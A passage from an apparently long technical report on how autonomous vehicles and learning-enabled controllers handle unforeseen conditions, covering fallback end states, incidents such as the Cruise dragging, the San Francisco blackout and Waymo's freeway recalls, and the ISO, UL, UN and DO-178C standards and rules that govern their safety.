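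These proofs often use worst-case bounds on uncertainty, which make the machine cautious. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, propose using conformal prediction to compute bounds during operation instead. Using such bounds to design a controller is circular, however, because engineers measure the model's errors in the states that one controller visits, and a changed controller visits different states, where the errors may be larger. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, warn that inserting the bound directly into the controller loses the guarantee, and work on a method that updates the controller in rounds.

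The most cautious option is to freeze learning in service. When Bosworth and Williams-Hayes held the weights in the F-15's controller at their recorded final values, they could explain the oscillation with ordinary linear analysis. Freezing a controller makes it much easier to examine, but also prevents it from learning to handle new damage. Shojaei's controller uses a compromise called Rapid Motor Adaptation. Its networks stay fixed after training, and only their running estimate of the fault changes. Engineers can then test the same networks that will fly, although a new kind of fault can still make the estimate wrong.

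## Stopping and asking for help in driverless cars

A driverless car can usually give up the trip when something goes wrong, unlike an aircraft with a jammed tail surface, which has to keep flying and so needs a controller that adapts. The car can stop in its lane, pull over, continue slowly or ask a person at a remote centre what to do. Each option is dangerous in some places, so the car has to judge its surroundings correctly to choose one, often just after misjudging those surroundings.

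### Four end states

Stopping in the lane is the simplest option for the software, because the car only has to brake. The main danger is being hit from behind. A following driver who is travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s), takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 20 m/s.

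A stopped car can also be in the way. Video from Austin on 1 March 2026 shows a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Needless stops can also injure people in the car. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch investigation that found sudden braking was the most common cause of injury to test drivers, often because the software reacted to debris that did not exist.

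Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to drive to the side of the road. It needs a clear path, a free space to stop in and nothing trapped under the car. On a freeway under repair, the crew may be working on the shoulder.

Continuing slowly is appropriate at a junction where the traffic lights have failed, because a car that stops there holds up the traffic behind it. But on the flooded road in April 2026, a Waymo car continued slowly and drove into the water.

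Asking for help lets a driverless car draw on human judgement. The Cyprus Mail explains that Waymo employs "fleet response" agents who answer questions from the driving software. Other companies let remote staff monitor or control their cars to varying degrees. But a car at 40 mph covers about 180 metres in ten seconds, so a helper who takes that long to answer is little use unless the car has already slowed or stopped. A request for help therefore must be combined with one of the other end states, and it depends on a working connection and an available helper.

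Passengers can tell the car to stop. Waymo's app and in-car screen, for example, have a Pull Over command, but the software chooses where the car stops.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi ran over the woman, stopped, and then began to pull over with her trapped beneath it, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes.

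According to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car up to the first impact. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the other car hit her in the next lane, one car length ahead. Philip Koopman, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the taxi had several possible ways to avoid hitting her as well. But it was not programmed to recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian. After that impact, the software lost track of her and in effect stopped accounting for her.

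The taxi detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent found: the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. The taxi responded to the supposed side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane, whereas a correct classification would have led to an emergency stop.

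In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Koopman traces the dragging of the woman to the taxi's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, a manoeuvre meant to make the car safer. Pulling over is reasonable after a sideswipe, since both cars can probably still move and are blocking traffic. But this taxi had already stopped, and staying still was the least harmful option available when the fallback made it move again. Koopman notes that the software did not detect that the taxi was dragging the woman, although her legs were partly in view of one of its cameras.

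In a Simplex design, engineers would have to show which states the fallback can safely start from. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car. The taxi had no reliable way to check this, and it moved anyway. A stricter rule would keep a car still after a collision until something confirms that it is safe to move.

Koopman suggests that after its crash with a pedestrian, the taxi could have waited for remote confirmation before moving. The remote assistance team seems to have known about the dragging almost immediately, although Cruise's crisis team worked it out only early the next morning. So people who could recognise the problem were probably available, but the taxi did not have to wait for them.

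If such a rule applied only after a collision with a pedestrian, it might never have taken effect, because the taxi's software had lost track of the pedestrian. A rule that applied after any impact would have taken effect, because the software had registered an impact. However, that rule would also make a car with a scratched door stand in traffic until somebody answered.

Koopman also suggested keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology was still in development, but that does not guarantee safety either. Federal investigators are examining 16 crashes by cars from Avride, a start-up that supplies driverless cars to Uber, and the Dallas Observer reports that a person was monitoring the system during every crash.

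Three weeks after the collision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits. One reason was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when it met the DMV the morning after the collision. Cruise later ceased operations.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. But the cars occasionally requested confirmation from a remote helper before crossing. Waymo said the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in these requests and that the delayed answers added to the congestion. Cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on. The company halted its service and resumed it a day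 later.

A dead traffic light was an anticipated situation with a written response, and it was sensible for any single car to request confirmation. Problems arose because so many cars requested it at the same time.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every five hours, and each request occupies a helper for one minute. On average, 3.3 helpers are busy. If the operator keeps ten on duty and requests arrive independently, a standard queueing formula (Erlang C) predicts that only about one request in 400 will have to wait. After months of such records, ten helpers would seem more than enough.

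If the power fails and 300 cars ask for help at once, ten helpers who together handle ten requests a minute will take half an hour to answer them all. Twenty helpers would take 15 minutes. To answer every car within a minute, the operator would need 300 helpers, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

The calculation for ordinary days assumes that requests for help are independent, meaning that one car's request does not make another's more likely. This assumption is false in a blackout, because the same event affects every car in the area and the cars all run similar software that responds to it in the same way. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The delay can also grow, because each waiting car blocks a lane and holds up cars that have already received an answer.

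A fault in the operator's own system can also stop many cars at once. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction made at least 100 driverless taxis stop in the middle of the road, according to Engadget. A recovery crew can tow away one stalled taxi, but a hundred can block several roads before the first crew arrives.

Waymo responded to the blackout by trying to reduce its cars' requests for human confirmation. It said that the confirmation process dated from early deployment and that it was adapting it to its fleet, by then more than 2,500 cars. An update would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dead signals "more decisively". This shortens the queue of requests, but it removes a human check from some crossings and helps only with power cuts. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake, which could damage roads and the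 mobile network as well as the traffic lights. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both think that operators should need further permits as their fleets grow.

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Officials can also mark out an area electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. Such an order could keep cars away from a danger that their own software would miss. But in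 a large emergency, companies would receive many calls from officials and many requests for help from cars in the same few minutes.

Operators can test the capacity of remote help without specifying what would cause cars to request it. The size of the fleet limits the number of simultaneous requests, so engineers can simulate every car requesting help at once and measure how long the responses take. They can also require each car to reach an acceptable end state when nobody responds, but they cannot determine in advance which end state will be acceptable on every street in every emergency.

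### What failed in 2026

Some cars did not detect that anything was wrong. In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, recalled more than a hundred vehicles whose software failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency. Engadget attributes the incident to a software glitch. In Phoenix in April, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones in six events, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

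Other cars detected the problem but responded badly, such as the one that slowed for the flood in April but did not stop. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after that incident and told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If the second cause applied, a behaviour meant to protect the cars led them in among the road crew's equipment. The school-bus violations also came from one sensible behaviour overriding another.

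In the collision involving a hidden police officer, the car also acted correctly at first. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that in May the car recognised the officer's signal and stopped before the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The software had not continued to apply the officer's command while the officer was out of sight. The Cruise taxi had similarly tracked a person correctly before losing track of her.

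A third group of cars stopped in harmful places. In May, videos showed two Waymo cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. The two cars had presumably also failed to act earlier, when they entered the water. The Wuhan taxis and the car that blocked the ambulance in Austin also belong in this group.

### Repeated fixes on the freeway

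Waymo began driving on California freeways in November 2025 and had to suspend freeway service twice in 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and Tiền Phong describe the later incidents in the table, and the company's filing for the June recall covers the earlier ones.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has added operational measures |
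| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, updates the software from 16 June and begins to resume service on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo narrows where the cars may drive on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | Waymo adds restrictions on 10 and 11 November |

The June software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also let its remote helpers do more to assist a car that had entered a zone. None of this prevented the autumn incidents, in which the cars mainly failed to notice the closures. Tiền Phong reports that in October and early November the cars failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, and could keep driving at high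 speed once inside.

On 6 November a Waymo car in San Francisco met a traffic break, in which police slow the traffic by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan says his first traffic break confused him and he stayed behind the police. The Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. It probably detected the patrol cars, since it tried to go round them, but did not recognise that they were controlling the traffic.

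On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the company then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for hand signals, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It had completed the software update for hand signals on 6 November, but it had no final remedy for closed lanes, only the ban on freeway driving.

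In June, Koopman questioned how Waymo validated its quick fixes in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*. He also asked whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which a single learned system turns sensor data into driving, had made fixes harder to get right. The autumn incidents strengthen his concern about validation, but they don't show whether end-to-end learning made fixes harder, because the filings do not trace the failures to a particular kind of software.

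A partial restriction of the operational design domain works only if the company knows where the danger will be. Waymo can remove a road from its maps before a planned closure. But a lane closure after a crash may not be on any schedule, and a traffic break isn't either. Keeping the cars off all freeways avoids this problem but makes trips longer, and the software must still handle police officers and closed lanes on ordinary streets.

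Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations", in the words of CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo can set up tests for the first two. There is no list of the situations in the third category, so neither Waymo nor the DMV can show that any set of tests covers it.

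### A good average and a poor response to surprises

The same company has a strong crash record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025, according to Engadget. Waymo's own figures show larger reductions but cover only serious cases. Engadget cites 94% fewer accidents with serious injuries, and Rivers cites a company claim from September 2026 of 95% fewer serious crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

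The independent comparison deserves more weight than the company's, but serious crashes are so rare that firm conclusions about them require a very large number of miles. Neither figure applies to other companies. Engadget reports, for example, that Tesla's driverless taxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin.

A driverless fleet can have a low average crash rate and still handle unfamiliar conditions poorly, because those conditions make up so few of its miles. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles in familiar and unfamiliar conditions alike. Suppose also that the fleet crashes 0.3 times per million miles in familiar conditions and 50 times per million miles in unfamiliar ones, which account for 0.1% of its driving. Over 100 million miles, the fleet would have about 30 crashes in familiar conditions and 5 in unfamiliar ones, compared with 100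 for human drivers. It would crash 65% less often than they do overall, even though its crash rate in unfamiliar conditions would be 50 times theirs.

The average also depends on how often the cars meet unfamiliar conditions. If the share of unfamiliar miles rose to 1%, because the fleet had moved onto freeways or into cities with different weather, the total would be about 80 crashes. At 2% it would be about 129, which is more than the human drivers' total. The real crash rate in unfamiliar conditions is unknown, partly because nobody records which miles were unfamiliar.

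Crash statistics also leave out much of the harm in this record. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 closed-lane incidents. The blackout, the Wuhan stoppage and the blocked ambulance would appear in a crash count only if something hit the stationary cars. A rate per mile would also be the same whether a hundred stoppages were spread over a year or happened in one city on one afternoon.

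Waymo's defenders can fairly argue that the absence of collisions is evidence of safety. A car that has misunderstood a road closure still brakes for a worker in front of it. In its school-bus filing to NHTSA, Waymo pointed out that the sensors its cars use to avoid people and collisions were fully working while the cars passed the buses. Hogan criticises the cars for trying to pass the police, but thinks they avoid obstacles well enough that the incident would probably not have ended badly. Obstacle avoidance, like the F-16's comparison of its path with the terrain, covers many causes with one requirement. But it doesn't cover dangers such as floodwater or an open trench, and the Cruise taxi did not detect the woman beneath it. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies are investigating.

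People handle surprises badly too. They drive into floods and pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they pass the buses before it decided on that recall. A fair comparison needs data on human drivers in the same unfamiliar conditions, which the published averages don't provide. Hogan is confident that any other driver would have slowed down for the traffic break and let the police lead.

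An advantage of fleets is that when one car makes a mistake, a single software update can correct it in every car. Hogan expects the cars to improve this way, "recall by recall". But this method works only after a condition has occurred, and the first corrections for the freeways did not solve the problem. Updates can also spread mistakes. The release that led to the school-bus violations had reached 3,067 vehicles by the time Waymo identified and corrected the fault.

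## What road-vehicle standards and rules require

Voluntary standards describe how manufacturers should decide, before selling a driverless car, whether it is safe enough in conditions that nobody has listed. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles, which will make much of this work a legal duty in countries that apply them. None of these documents contains a test that could show a car will recover from an unforeseen condition, so manufacturers have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep checking that argument while the cars are in use.

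### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers work out which hazards a malfunction could cause, rate the risk of each and set safety goals. They must then prevent or control the hardware failures and design mistakes that would violate a goal. If a wheel-speed sensor's wire breaks, for example, the car can compare the sensor's reading with those from the other three wheels and detect the error before acting on it.

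This method "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the public draft of ISO 21448. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption. It covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits on what the sensors and software can do, and it applies to machine learning. An insufficiency usually does no harm until a triggering condition exposes it. In Phoenix, the insufficiency was that Waymo's software mispredicted the motion of a crookedly towed pickup, and the triggering condition was encountering one.

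Some causes belong under both standards, and the draft treats the effects of weather this way. Heavy rain, for example, can short-circuit a connector, which is a fault, or blur the view of a camera that is working correctly, which exposes an insufficiency.

A fallback also starts differently for faults and insufficiencies. The draft defines a fallback as a response to a failure, a detected insufficiency or detected potentially hazardous behaviour. Faults often produce an impossible reading that a simple check can catch, but an insufficiency may produce no such reading. If a car does not detect a closed lane, for example, nothing triggers its fallback.

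### Known and unknown scenarios

The published standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), divides scenarios into four areas.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. The crooked tow was presumably in Area 3 until December 2023. The collisions moved it to Area 2, and if Waymo's update works, it is now in Area 1.

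"Unknown" here means unknown to the people doing the analysis. Traffic breaks are familiar to California's police but unknown to a manufacturer that has never heard of them. The term is also slightly broader than "unforeseen condition", because an unknown scenario could be in the training data without anyone having noticed.

Clause 10 covers known scenarios. Engineers verify the sensing, the planning algorithm and the actuation separately, then the integrated system. For the crooked tow, they could check whether the sensors measure the pickup's angle, whether the planner leaves enough room when given the correct angle, and whether the steering follows the plan. They could then drive the whole car past tows at many angles and speeds. The clause ends with an evaluation of the residual risk, because the tests cover only some of the possible angles and speeds.

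Clause 11, which covers unknown scenarios, has no such series of checks because there is no described scenario to check against. It consists mainly of an evaluation of the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. It takes up about two of the standard's 181 pages, although an annex in the draft gives further guidance on validation. The draft's examples of validation are long-term vehicle tests and simulation.

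The manufacturer needs an acceptance criterion to judge the results. The draft's suggestions include a maximum number of incidents per hour and a rate of one accident per X kilometres derived from traffic statistics, but it does not specify X. Such criteria have the advantage of counting incidents whatever their cause, including conditions that nobody has named.

The result is still an estimate, not a proof. Once a test drive reveals a hazardous scenario, that scenario is known and belongs under Clause 10. Area 3 then contains only the hazardous scenarios that testing hasn't encountered. Long testing can provide statistical evidence that these scenarios are rare, but it can't show how the car would respond to them.

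A car can even meet the criterion without being able to recover. Suppose the limit is one crash per million kilometres, counting only crashes in unforeseen conditions. Car A encounters a dangerous unforeseen condition once every two million kilometres and always crashes, which gives 0.5 crashes per million kilometres. Car B encounters one every 100,000 kilometres and recovers 90% of the time, which gives one crash per million kilometres. Both cars satisfy the limit, and car A has the lower crash rate. On car B's roads, however, car A would crash ten times per million kilometres.

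### Safety cases, learned components and whole systems

ISO 21448 contains little specifically on learned components. The draft covered machine learning in about six pages of an annex, and ISO's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), marks the standard "to be revised". Three other documents go further on learned components, fallback or the overall argument.

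| Document | Edition | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Electrical and electronic faults |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | Hazards without a fault |
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | The safety case for vehicles that drive themselves |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | Components that use machine learning or other AI |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Design and validation of whole automated driving systems |

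Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard centred on the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists topics the argument must address, including machine learning, departures from the operational design domain and behaviour after failures. An independent assessor then reviews the case.

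UL 4600 also addresses unknowns by requiring safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds in use. If a manufacturer claims that its cars enter closed lanes less than once in ten million miles, it has to count the entries. Too many entries would refute the claim, even if nobody got hurt. The standard does not set the rate or prescribe a set of tests that would establish safety.

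ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the approach of ISO 26262 to learned components and extends that of ISO 21448. Engineers have to specify what the component must do, show that its training and test data suit the intended conditions, argue that it is safe enough, and monitor it after release. Checking the data can reveal a gap that someone knows how to describe, such as a lack of snowy night scenes, but is much less likely to reveal a missing combination that nobody thought to describe, such as the crooked tow.

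ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated driving system, including what it does when it cannot continue. It applies to level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and level 4 systems, which must reach a minimal risk condition without one. Treating the system as a whole matters for recovery because the monitor, the fallback and the end state can each meet their own requirements and still fail together. The Cruise taxi, for example, carried out a permitted manoeuvre because of an earlier wrong classification.

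### When the UN rules take effect

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is the UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026, alongside UN Regulation No. 185. The two regulations have largely the same requirements but serve different legal systems. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which authorities approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. The global regulation falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

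Reports differ on when Regulation No. 185 takes effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026. But in its legal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still described the regulation as a draft. It will be adopted and enter into force when six months have passed, which should be about 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object before then.

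Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has no comparable date, because it takes effect only through national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation, and must explain in writing why if it finds that it cannot. The US regulator is consulting on voluntary guidance until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the UN working papers. The guidance may have chapters on safety cases, work zones and behaviour after a crash. The European Union already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March.

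### What manufacturers have to do

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal that became the global regulation. Manufacturers must have

- a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding, reducing and tracking risks throughout a vehicle's life;
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads;
- a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task safely;
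- a system for monitoring the vehicles after sale and reporting what happens.

The draft's central requirement is the safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account by the law firm Sidley, calls the "center of gravity". The manufacturer has to identify the hazards, show how it has reduced them, and argue that the residual risk is not unreasonable. Authorities examine the evidence, including whether the simulations are credible, and may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. They could use those extra tests to try a situation that the manufacturer has not prepared for. This is the closest the rules come to testing how a vehicle handles unforeseen conditions, although a pass would cover only the situation tested.

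Some driving requirements are broad enough to cover unforeseen conditions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and developers of driverless cars in the United States, quotes several from the draft of early 2026. The system had to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", and its driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". Like the F-16's ground-clearance requirement, the ban on causing collisions does not depend on a list of possible causes, but no finite set of drives can show that a car will always meet it.

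That draft also listed "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer, among the car's duties after a collision. The Cruise taxi would not have pulled over if it had followed this rule. The Alliance objects that in many places no such agent will arrive quickly. Koopman's suggestion of remote confirmation would shorten the wait, but the remote helper would have to see what the car's software had missed.

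The system also has to manage the limits of its operational design domain and, where necessary, fall back to a mitigated risk condition, the UN rules' term for a minimal risk condition. The new term is arguably more accurate, since stopping reduces the risk but may not minimise it. GRVA, the forum's working party on automated vehicles, amended the fallback requirements shortly before the June vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), so the final requirements may differ from the draft in some details.

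The final wording also needs clarifying. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stating expressly that a system that relies on a person to take over must go to a mitigated risk condition if too little time remains for the handover. Otherwise, they explained, the car could leave control to someone who is not ready for it. A British paper raises the possibility of new requirements for cars when expected remote help does not arrive, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

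### A successful stop in an unsafe place

The rules specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where it should do so. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises guidance proposed in 2026, under which a car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights. The guidance's examples include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the highway or in the nearest parking space. A car that stops in its lane just past a bend could therefore meet this description.

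Manufacturers have to report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. In April 2026, SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards, pointed out that they do not have to report that a car reached the condition in an unsafe place, or that a conflict with other traffic arose during the condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises SAE's comment, in which SAE also noted that the regulation does not define an unsafe place.

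The working group's later decisions left this gap open. In July it revised its guidance on failures to reach a mitigated risk condition. The new text counts it as a failure if the car does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. But the group removed the provisions on the choice of stopping place and postponed the question of stops that contribute to a later collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date for the guidance, which is not meant to add obligations. In September, Canada was still proposing clearer wording for the possible resting positions, and Britain listed the definition of a mitigated risk condition among the open questions.

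An unsafe stop that leads to a serious crash may still be reportable, because the draft's thresholds included injuries that need medical attention and damage that needs a tow. The gap mainly affects stops that do harm in other ways or that do no harm only by luck. A car that blocks an ambulance, or stops on a level crossing minutes before a train is due, may have done exactly what its fallback specified. Before anyone dies, a regulator could learn the most about end states from cases like these.

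The omission is partly understandable, because whether a place is safe depends on the traffic, the sight lines and other activity nearby. A rule that banned stopping in the lane would also make cars more likely to attempt manoeuvres like Cruise's. But even without a perfect definition of a safe place, manufacturers could report the location and duration of every fallback stop on a public road, and the authority could judge whether the place was safe.

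### An argument instead of a pass mark

In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote the two regulations presented the drafts and said that they rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This is especially true of unforeseen conditions. A manufacturer can fail by leaving them out of its safety case or by ignoring reports from the road, but the rules set no recovery rate its cars must reach.

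This choice makes sense because developers soon train for every situation on a fixed list of tests, and passing then shows little about how a car handles other situations. Cars also change with every software update. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, supports combining a safety management system with a safety case because together they can keep safety claims valid as the software and the area of operation change. A written argument also lets reviewers examine its assumptions. If a company claims that ten remote helpers are enough because requests arrive independently, a reviewer can ask in advance about a power cut, when many cars could request help at once.

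Consumer Reports mainly worries that nobody independent will check a manufacturer's safety case. In the United States, NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are on the road, so safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its cars are safe enough. Consumer Reports wants either NHTSA or independent experts to assess the claims. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority assesses them before vehicles are sold, so the same kind of document may be examined much more closely in one country than in another.

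The Alliance supported ratification of the global regulation but criticised it from the opposite direction. It argues that nobody can yet measure equivalence to a competent and careful driver, and that the draft set no threshold for "sufficient" validation, so testing might never end. It also considers a ban on causing collisions impossible to meet, because sensors can be obscured, road users are unpredictable and vehicles cannot stop instantly. In its view, rules about a company's internal processes do not guarantee a minimum level of safety, and outside reviewers cannot remove the subjectivity.

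Both organisations want more objective criteria, and the Alliance recommends measurements and acceptance criteria for particular scenarios. This is reasonable for known hazards. Regulators could require cars to pass a standard test with closed lanes, and in a Consumer Reports survey 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars. But somebody has to write down a scenario before anyone can measure performance in it. More of these tests would improve the evidence for Area 2, while Area 3 would still depend on the safety case. If regulators accepted only what they could measure this way, they would not assess unforeseen conditions at all.

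The rest is judged against a competent and careful driver, but guidance discussed in July treats this as a general concept and expects each manufacturer to explain how it applies it. The manufacturer therefore interprets the standard, chooses much of the evidence and writes the argument. Britain has also found that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. Learned controllers are even harder to review. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the group consider specific requirements for end-to-end systems, because it is difficult to see how these systems reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or trace the cause of an accident. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its next proposals, so manufacturers will have to argue for the safety of such systems before any specific requirements exist.

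The draft leaves much to argument, so reporting after sale matters a good deal. Manufacturers must notify authorities quickly of critical occurrences, send further reports soon afterwards and describe wider trends at regular intervals. These reports can show that a safety case was wrong, but only after the unforeseen condition has occurred.

Earlier warning requires measurements of near misses. In October, the European Commission presented a test of two such measurements, using data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the ROC curve of 0.883, and the predicted time to a collision did so with 0.832. Both measurements are useful for conflicts between vehicles, but neither would detect a car driving alone into floodwater, so the choice of indicators again depends on which dangers someone has thought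 of.

Consumer Reports proposes records that depend less on the kind of danger. Each report would state whether the car had left its operational design domain, whether it had prompted a person to take over or started a fallback, and whether a remote helper was involved. Manufacturers would also disclose the miles driven. Regulators could then compare how often different fleets start a fallback. To learn how often fallbacks succeed, regulators would also need records of those that ended without a reportable incident.

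## What aviation and machinery standards require

Carmakers can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but developers of airborne software have traditionally had to show that the software does exactly what its requirements describe. Nobody can yet show this for a trained network. Aviation's most developed response is to verify the parts around the network instead of the network itself. The standards for approving the network are still drafts. Machinery makers work to numerical failure targets, which are hard to apply to a network's mistakes.

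### Approving airborne software

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a way to show that airborne software is fit for approval. Engineers first assign the software a development assurance level, from A (the strictest) to E, based on how much harm a failure could do and on the type of aircraft. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of EUROCAE, the European body that writes aviation standards, a catastrophic failure condition calls for level A on a large passenger aircraft but perhaps only level C on many small ones.

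The engineers then write requirements, refine them until they are detailed enough to program from, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They also base the tests on the requirements, and use structural coverage analysis to measure which parts of the code those tests have run.

Suppose the software must retract the landing gear when the pilot raises the lever and the aircraft is off the ground. A programmer has left in a shortcut that also retracts the gear whenever a maintenance flag is set. No requirement mentions the flag, so no test sets it, and the coverage analysis shows that the shortcut's code never ran. The engineers have to resolve the gap, usually by adding a missing test or requirement or by deleting the code.

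At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at level A they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the lever and the ground sensor, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the lever condition false, and one with only the sensor condition false. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), a presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes the aim as showing that "there are no surprises".

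### Why these steps fail for a network

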